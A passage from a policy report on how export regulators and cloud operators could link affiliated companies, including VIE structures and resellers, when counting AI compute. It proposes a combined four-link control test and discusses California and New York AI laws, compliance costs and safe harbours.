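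Ownership and control tests both correctly treat Tencent and Datasection as separate companies. Datasection can choose its other tenants, borrow money and replace its managers without asking Tencent. A regulator who stretched the definition of control to link them would make the count of compute less accurate. If a data center had 100 million TPP and rented 60 million to one developer, treating the operator as the developer's affiliate would attribute all 100 million to that developer, including 40 million that other tenants were using.

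An operator might go bankrupt if its main tenant left, and the tenant could use that threat to get a lower price or a faster installation. But it still couldn't run jobs on servers rented to somebody else. Attributing compute by use credits the tenant with exactly the capacity it has rented, so there is no need to decide how much dependence amounts to control.

For an arm's-length rental, it is useful to know who the computing is done for. The November 2026 rule addresses this by covering access provided "to or for" a company headquartered in China. The contract will normally name the user if the rental is direct, but if there is an intermediary, the data center's contract may name only the intermediary, so the regulator also needs the intermediary's agreement with its customer.

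Payments and technical records can support or contradict those contracts. If a reseller claims to use all its servers itself, but one developer pays it a monthly sum that closely matches its rental bill, the payment casts doubt on that claim. Access logs can show which accounts submitted jobs, although a reseller's customers may all appear under the reseller's name. None of these checks requires the data center to read anyone's model or training data.

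Once the user is known, affiliation matters again, because the user's compute may have to be added to an affiliate's. If an intermediary had obtained 7 million TPP for the example group's Malaysian subsidiary, identifying that subsidiary as the user would not settle whether to add the 7 million TPP to the Singapore subsidiary's compute.

### Gaps of definition and gaps of information

A regulator can find out why a rule missed a connection by considering whether the rule would still miss it if every relevant document were available. If it would, the rule's definition is at fault; otherwise, the problem was missing information.

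In a disclosed VIE structure, the group's stake in the operating company would be zero under an ownership test, even if the regulator had read every control contract and the full share register. A rule that counted a contractual right to choose the directors would connect the company to the group using only what had already been disclosed.

Many existing definitions, including the British sanctions test, would cover hidden control, where a person directs a company without owning it. A regulator with that definition would still have needed evidence to decide who was running Megaspeed in June 2025. Adding "control" to a rule would give officials a legal reason to ask who directs a company, but they would have to verify the answer.

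The link between DeepSeek and High-Flyer is well known, so the difficulty is mostly in deciding how much weight to give a common founder. A special-management share is often public, but the rights attached to it may not be. The identity of a reseller's customer is usually unknown, and a test of affiliation would be the wrong test even if the regulator identified the customer.

Changing a definition takes comparatively little work. The regulator has to draft the wording well and customers have to answer another question, but listed groups have already done the analysis for their accounts. Obtaining missing information requires continuing work and legal powers. A regulator can make customers declare who directs them and for whom they compute, punish false answers, inspect sites and obtain bank records.

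Even police can take a long time to establish who controls a company. In a separate case about server purchases, the Singapore Police Force (2026) needed an investigation to find out who controlled Luxuriate Your Life, a company that now faces fraud charges along with three others. For the Megaspeed inquiry, Singapore has repeatedly asked the US authorities since September 2025 to help it get cooperation from the American server maker Supermicro. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported that the country had received only limited information or assistance by November 2026.

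Inspections are also expensive, so it matters which customers a regulator inspects. Suppose it can inspect 50 of 1,000 customers a year. If it chose at random, each customer would have a 5 percent chance of inspection each year, and a concealed connection would last 20 years on average before an inspector looked. If only 60 of those customers rented more than 5 million TPP and the regulator inspected only those 60, each would have an 83 percent chance each year. The 60 would include both subsidiaries in the example group.

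A regulator that already links disclosed VIEs automatically could save inspectors' visits for customers whose public documents don't explain who directs them or who uses their servers, instead of wasting some on looking for control that a listed group has described in its annual report.

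## Combining the tests for cloud and data-center customers

To link companies automatically, a cloud provider needs a rule its staff can apply when a customer opens an account. No existing test is enough on its own. A share-ownership test misses the operating company, many private groups publish no financial statements, and CFIUS officials have weeks and a full set of documents to make a judgment that a provider would have to make from a form. A combined test could use each method for the companies it identifies reliably. No government has adopted the combination below, although most of its parts come from existing rules.

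### Four links

An operator would count compute together if any of these applied:

1. One company owns more than half of another, or a third company owns more than half of both, directly or through a chain of such holdings.
2. The same consolidated accounts include both companies, or would have to if the group's top company were listed.
3. One company has a contractual right to direct most of the other's votes, to appoint or remove its chief executive or most of its directors, to buy most of its shares at any time for a nominal price, or to take most of its profit.
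4. One company rents the compute for the other.

Share ownership is the easiest test to apply, and it will settle most cases. The threshold should be more than 50 percent, although OFAC and the suspended Affiliates Rule use 50 percent or more. Suppose two rival AI developers each own 50 percent of a joint venture. At a threshold of 50 percent or more, the venture would link to both rivals and link them to each other. If each rival rented 10 million TPP and the venture rented 4 million, all three would count as one customer with 24 million. Under the higher threshold, they would count as three separate customers. No venture could link two owners this way, because only one company can own more than half of it.

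An operator shouldn't add up the stakes of unrelated owners either. The Affiliates Rule does this, and the US-China Business Council, which represents around 270 American companies that do business in China, criticised it in comments to BIS. In the council's example, two unrelated listed companies each own 30 percent of a joint venture. The rule covers the venture even though neither owner controls it, but would not cover a company in which one listed owner had 49 percent and special rights to run the business. The council's members want a narrower rule, yet one of its proposals would also count control through a board or shareholder agreement.

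Shares held by a nominee should count as belonging to whoever directs their votes, which is how British sanctions rules treat some nominees. Otherwise, 30 unrelated clients could be counted as one customer because the same trust company held shares for them. The share chain also stops at individuals, so that a founder's private businesses don't automatically count as part of the listed group.

The accounts link covers listed groups with VIE structures, whose auditors have already reviewed the question of control. The list of contractual rights is for private groups like Moonshot, whose accounts an operator can't read. The right to direct votes or appoint directors gives a group power over the company, so either should be enough unless the group can show that it has lost control in practice, as GigaMedia did. An option or a claim on profits is weaker evidence. It suggests that the registered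 owners have little interest left in the company, but the customer should be able to rebut it by showing that someone outside the group chooses the company's board. The wording should also cover rights that have the same effect under another name, such as Alibaba's newer version of the option.

The fourth link reassigns a quantity of compute without merging the companies. If a reseller rents 30 million TPP and passes 5 million of it to a developer, only those 5 million count against the developer. An operator should first ask who uses the servers, because the other links start from that user.

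The first link is modeled on OFAC's rule, the second on OECD tax rules, the rights over votes and directors on British sanctions law, and the fourth link on the phrase "to or for" in the November 2026 chip rule. The new elements are combining them to count compute by customer, letting an option or a profit share create a presumption by itself, and setting different ways to rebut each right. Many operators would be collecting some of this information for the due diligence that BIS already expects of data centers.

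### Why one link is enough

If the rule required several links at once, a group could avoid it by removing one of them. A VIE structure has no share link between the group and the operating company, so any rule that required share ownership plus another link would always miss it.

Any one link is enough to count the group and the operating company together, so the group would have to remove them all. It would have to remove the accounts link by taking the operating company's revenue out of its own accounts, and the contractual link by giving the nominees back their votes and profits. The nominees could then run the company for themselves, and counting the two separately would usually be correct.

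A single chain can also include both shareholdings and contracts. Such a chain connects the example group's Malaysian subsidiary to its Singapore one, so an operator that checked only shares or only contracts would miss the connection.

However, each link adds its own mistakes. If an operator had 980 unrelated customers and each of the first three links wrongly joined 0.5 percent of them, up to about 15 would end up in the wrong group. Many of those mistakes would change nothing because the combined total would still be below the threshold. A prompt review of evidence about who chooses the board could correct the others.

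### Customers who don't answer

Operators will depend on customers to disclose their contracts. If an unanswered question counted as "no link", a group that wanted to hide a link could leave the form blank without penalty.

US export rules offer a precedent for treating a customer's silence about its ownership differently. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* describes "Red Flag 29" of the Affiliates Rule, which generally requires an exporter to get a licence if it can't determine the size of a listed owner's stake in a customer. The requirement applies to the exporter, but a customer that refuses to answer may not get the goods.

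If a customer doesn't answer, the operator can't add an unknown amount of compute to the customer's total, but it could treat the customer as having already reached the compute threshold. Under the hypothetical due-diligence tier, the customer would then face extra checks, which it could end by answering. The November rule would be harsher, because it would require the operator to seek a licence or refuse the business.

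Some honest customers will never have seen the control contracts, so the form should let their parent or another company in the group reply. A signed statement would probably also cause fewer legal problems than copies of the contracts, because China restricts what companies may send to foreign law-enforcement agencies.

Very small customers could skip the questions, but the exemption limit has to be well below the threshold. If the operator questioned only customers renting more than 6 million TPP, half of the 12 million threshold, the example group could avoid questions by dividing its 14 million TPP among three companies. With a limit of 1.2 million TPP, it would need 12 companies. That limit is about 76 H100s, which rent for around $1.9 million a year at the price used earlier, so a customer of that size should be able to complete a form.

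### The example group under each test

The table applies each test to the group's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, with the Cayman parent's managers in Singapore.

| Test | One customer? | Linked to China? | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share ownership | No | Malaysian subsidiary only | Share registers |
| Ultimate parent, traced by shares | No, because they have different parents | Malaysian subsidiary only | Share registers; evidence of where each parent's managers work |
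| Ultimate parent, traced by control | Yes | Neither | Share registers, control contracts; evidence of where the parent's managers work |
| Consolidated accounts | Yes | Not covered by the test | Cayman parent's annual report; confirmation that it includes both subsidiaries |
| Control under CFIUS or British sanctions definitions | Yes | Neither, if only the top controller counts | Power of attorney |
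| Use for another company | No, unless one rents for the other | Only if the servers work for a company headquartered in China | Resale contracts, payment records, access logs |
| Combined test | Yes, with 14 million TPP | Malaysian subsidiary only, unless the Singapore subsidiary rents for a Chinese company | Signed answers, share registers, annual report; contracts if someone disputes the answers |

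For the China column, the combined test uses the three-part rule from the headquarters discussion, which covers the customer itself, the top of its share chain, and the top of its control chain.

The two columns have to stay separate. Counting the subsidiaries as one customer puts the group 2 million TPP over the due-diligence threshold, but it doesn't make the Singapore subsidiary Chinese. If every member of a group took on the nationality of any other member, an American manufacturer with one subsidiary running a factory in Shanghai would count as a Chinese customer.

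### Affiliates in California and New York law

Two US states use control to decide which companies count together under AI law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The text of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) has the same definition. The governor has signed the bill, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

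Neither law defines control. Their wording closely follows federal securities rules, in which control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. If a court used that meaning, an operating company under a full set of VIE contracts would be an affiliate of the group. Companies run by the same founder could also be affiliates, because the definition includes common control and doesn't require shared accounts.

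Both laws count affiliates' revenue when measuring a developer's size. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish certain facts about its models and report serious safety incidents. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

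The example group is much too small for either law to apply. Its chips, which total 14 million TPP, would take nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations, even at their theoretical peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Suppose a larger group trained a model with that much compute in its Singapore subsidiary and earned $600 million a year, $270 million of it through its operating company. If the operating company were an affiliate, the subsidiary would be a large frontier developer. If it weren't, only $330 million would count, and the subsidiary would not need the risk framework. Either way, the operating company would have no duties of its own, because the laws place them on the developer.

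The laws don't add up affiliates' compute in the same way. They count compute by model, including the original training run and later fine-tuning. Suppose one company trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and its affiliate then added 5 × 10^25. The model's total would be above the threshold, but each company could argue that it had not itself used enough compute to be a frontier developer. New York's law might defeat that argument because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's definitions have no such wording, so the argument might be stronger in California.

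A vague definition of control is less of a problem for developers under these laws than it would be for cloud providers, because a developer that has to add up its affiliates' revenue can check its own contracts and accounts, while a provider would have to judge someone else's.

New York will also collect ownership information. If a large frontier developer and its parent are both privately held, the developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially, and it can be fined $1,000 a day for missing or false information.

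For a VIE structure, this filing could leave out the group. If the Malaysian subsidiary trained a frontier model, its filing might name only the operating company and the founders. The Act doesn't define "beneficially own", and the WFOE would appear only if the phrase included power over votes, as it does in federal securities law. The office that will administer the Act can require more information by regulation, so it could ask for a list of affiliates and the contracts that connect them.

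California could also clarify its rules, because its Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definition of a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether the decision could be simpler. Both considerations favor a short list of rights over an undefined word.

The draft federal *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) offers one possible fuller definition of control. It treats a company as controlling another if it has at least 25 percent of the votes, can choose most of the board, or otherwise has "a controlling influence". The board test would cover the WFOE's power to appoint the operating company's directors. The draft adds up users and research spending across affiliates, but not compute. A developer would have to publish a safety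 framework once it and its affiliates under common control had spent $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months.

The 25 percent threshold would make the draft a poor model for counting compute. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. If that stake carried proportional voting rights, the definition would make the two companies affiliates, even though they compete. The definition's last part, "a controlling influence", is as open to interpretation as the state laws. But Ball is more practical about timing. When a developer crosses the spending threshold, the deadline runs from the date its audited accounts first show the crossing, so the developer and the regulator can work from the same document.

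### What the test would cost operators

The right to "most of the profit" is the part of the combined test most likely to misclassify an ordinary contract as control. For example, a franchised shop with $1 million in sales and $100,000 in profit before royalties might owe a royalty of 6 percent of sales. That is $60,000, or 60 percent of the profit, even though the owner hires the staff and chooses the managers. Excluding fees based on sales would fix this case, but VIE groups could then rewrite their service fees as a percentage of sales. A safer rule would keep the presumption of control and let the shop's owner rebut it by showing who appoints the board.

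Loans need a different exception. A lender often gains the right to vote pledged shares after a default. That right should count only once the lender can use it, which is close to how CFIUS treats foreign lenders. By contrast, the power of attorney in a VIE structure applies from the day the nominees sign. Supply contracts are easier, because even a customer that buys all its servers from one company normally keeps its own votes and directors.

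Smaller operators will struggle more with the documents than with the definitions. Thea Kendler, a former senior export-control official, told Axios that the Affiliates Rule's success would depend partly on whether small and medium companies could handle its demands (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*). She noted that it required new checks even from companies with no business in China. The US-China Business Council reported that screening firms were charging six-figure sums for ownership data.

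Even a $100,000 cost would be about 1 percent of a year's rent from a customer with 7 million TPP, but more than 5 percent for one with 1.2 million. An operator with only a few small customers couldn't easily absorb that cost. The combined test should therefore not depend on purchased databases or on operators reading contracts in Chinese. An operator can establish the contractual rights from the group's signed answer, and can check a listed group's answer against its annual report.

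The council's 2025 member survey suggests that due diligence was already difficult before the Affiliates Rule. Sixty-two percent of respondents named it as a primary challenge in complying with export controls, and 53 percent cited delayed or unclear administrative processes. The survey came out in July, two months before the rule, so it can't measure the burden of tracing affiliates under the rule. The respondents also have an interest in lighter controls. Still, the survey is good evidence that a new rule would add to an existing burden.

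If honest mistakes brought penalties, operators would have reason to fear a test that involved judgment. The council argues that strict liability doesn't belong in this part of export law, which prohibits exporters from "knowingly" supplying a barred user. It also argues that BIS introduced strict liability only in explanatory material. Whatever the right reading of that rule, a control test should punish operators only for failing to ask, or for ignoring evidence that an answer is false. Customers that lie should face penalties. BIS already uses a knowledge standard in its November rule.

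Ownership calculations can also go wrong. In an example from the council's comment, one listed company owns 30 percent of a business, another owns 25 percent, and a third listed company owns half of the second company. The council halves the 25 percent and gets a total of 42.5 percent, below the threshold. Under the "light switch" method described earlier, the 25 percent counts in full and the total is 55 percent. Because a trade association made this mistake in a formal submission, a bright-line rule also needs worked examples and some tolerance for error.

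The remaining cost is lost business. In the same survey, 56 percent of respondents reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls, and 49 percent reported losing them to other foreign firms. These figures count companies that lost any sales and cover all export controls on all goods. They don't show how many cloud customers would leave because of a question about control.

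Some suppliers have accepted such losses voluntarily. According to Axios, Anthropic decided about a month before the Affiliates Rule to cut ties with companies more than 50 percent owned by a parent in China. Under that policy, Anthropic would refuse the example group's Malaysian subsidiary but could still serve the Singapore one.

How easily customers can avoid a rule by switching providers depends on what the rule applies to. If a country imposed a due-diligence tier only on its own cloud companies, a group could rent from a foreign provider. The November rule is harder to avoid because it applies to controlled chips in data centers "wherever located". BIS also warns that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. A customer could still move to an operator that uses Chinese chips, and no rule about affiliates would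 prevent that.

### Safe harbours, certificates and official lists

A *safe harbour* protects a company from penalties if it takes specified steps. The one proposed by the US-China Business Council would require an exporter to:

- obtain official registry extracts for the customer and its known parents
- buy a report from a reputable provider of ownership data
- get a statement from the customer, under penalty of perjury, that restricted parties don't own 50 percent or more of it
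- find no evidence to the contrary

The exporter could then rely on the result for 365 days unless credible new information appeared. The council would also let companies use audited accounts, annual reports and a lawyer's memorandum as evidence.

This safe harbour would give operators much more certainty, but the example group could qualify for it without lying. Suppose BIS had listed the Cayman parent. The Malaysian subsidiary could supply registry extracts tracing its ownership to the two founders, and a data provider's report might show the same. The subsidiary could then truthfully swear that the Cayman parent owned none of it, and the safe harbour would protect the exporter in the case that the ownership test misses. To prevent this, the sworn statement would have to cover all four links, including who can direct the votes and who will use the servers.

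The reliance period is also long for cloud computing. A group could sign control contracts the day after its customer made the statement and rent servers for almost a year before anyone asked again. Customers should have to report a change within weeks, and operators should keep their protection until they learn of the change.

US chip policy already uses certification. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters seeking case-by-case review of chip sales to China under the January 2026 rule must certify, among other things, that they have safeguards for identifying customers and controlling remote access. But a certificate's value depends on who signs it and what happens if it is false. A US prosecutor may struggle to pursue a manager in Malaysia for perjury. An operator that discovers a false certificate can cut off the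 servers, but by then the customer may have finished training its model.

Official lists would save operators some work. The council wants BIS to publish an indicative list of affiliates, because it estimates that the Affiliates Rule directly covers more than 20,000 Chinese companies and fears that commercial databases will produce conflicting answers. Paul, Weiss points out that the government's existing Consolidated Screening List doesn't include affiliates that BIS has not named.

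A list of VIE operating companies would be easier to start. Publicly traded groups describe their main operating companies in public filings, and the congressional commission's count of 286 Chinese companies on US exchanges in 2025 suggests that the number of reports to read would be manageable. The list would still omit private groups and many minor subsidiaries, and a group can register a new company faster than an agency can publish an update. An operator should be able to rely on the list to link two companies, but should never treat a company's absence from it as proof that the company is independent.

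A regulator could rule on disputed cases before the customer places an order. Officials would read the contracts once, with translators if necessary, and every operator could use the answer. BIS already issues advisory opinions, and the council asks for more of them. Its two opinions on cloud computing, from 2009 and 2014, shaped BIS's treatment of remote access until November 2026. A ruling on control would need an expiry date and would lapse if the contracts changed.

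The option to ask for a ruling mostly helps companies that want to prove they are separate, since a group that conceals its contracts won't use it. Those companies would need a quick answer. According to the council, the process for a company to ask BIS to exclude it from a parent's listing has rarely been used and has seldom succeeded. If rebutting a link took as long as that process, the presumption would in effect be final for any customer that needed servers this year. A 30-day deadline would put the burden of delay on the regulator if customers were treated as separate whenever the regulator missed it. Some groups would then get through because officials were busy, so the regulator should be able to correct the count later without penalising an operator that relied on the result.
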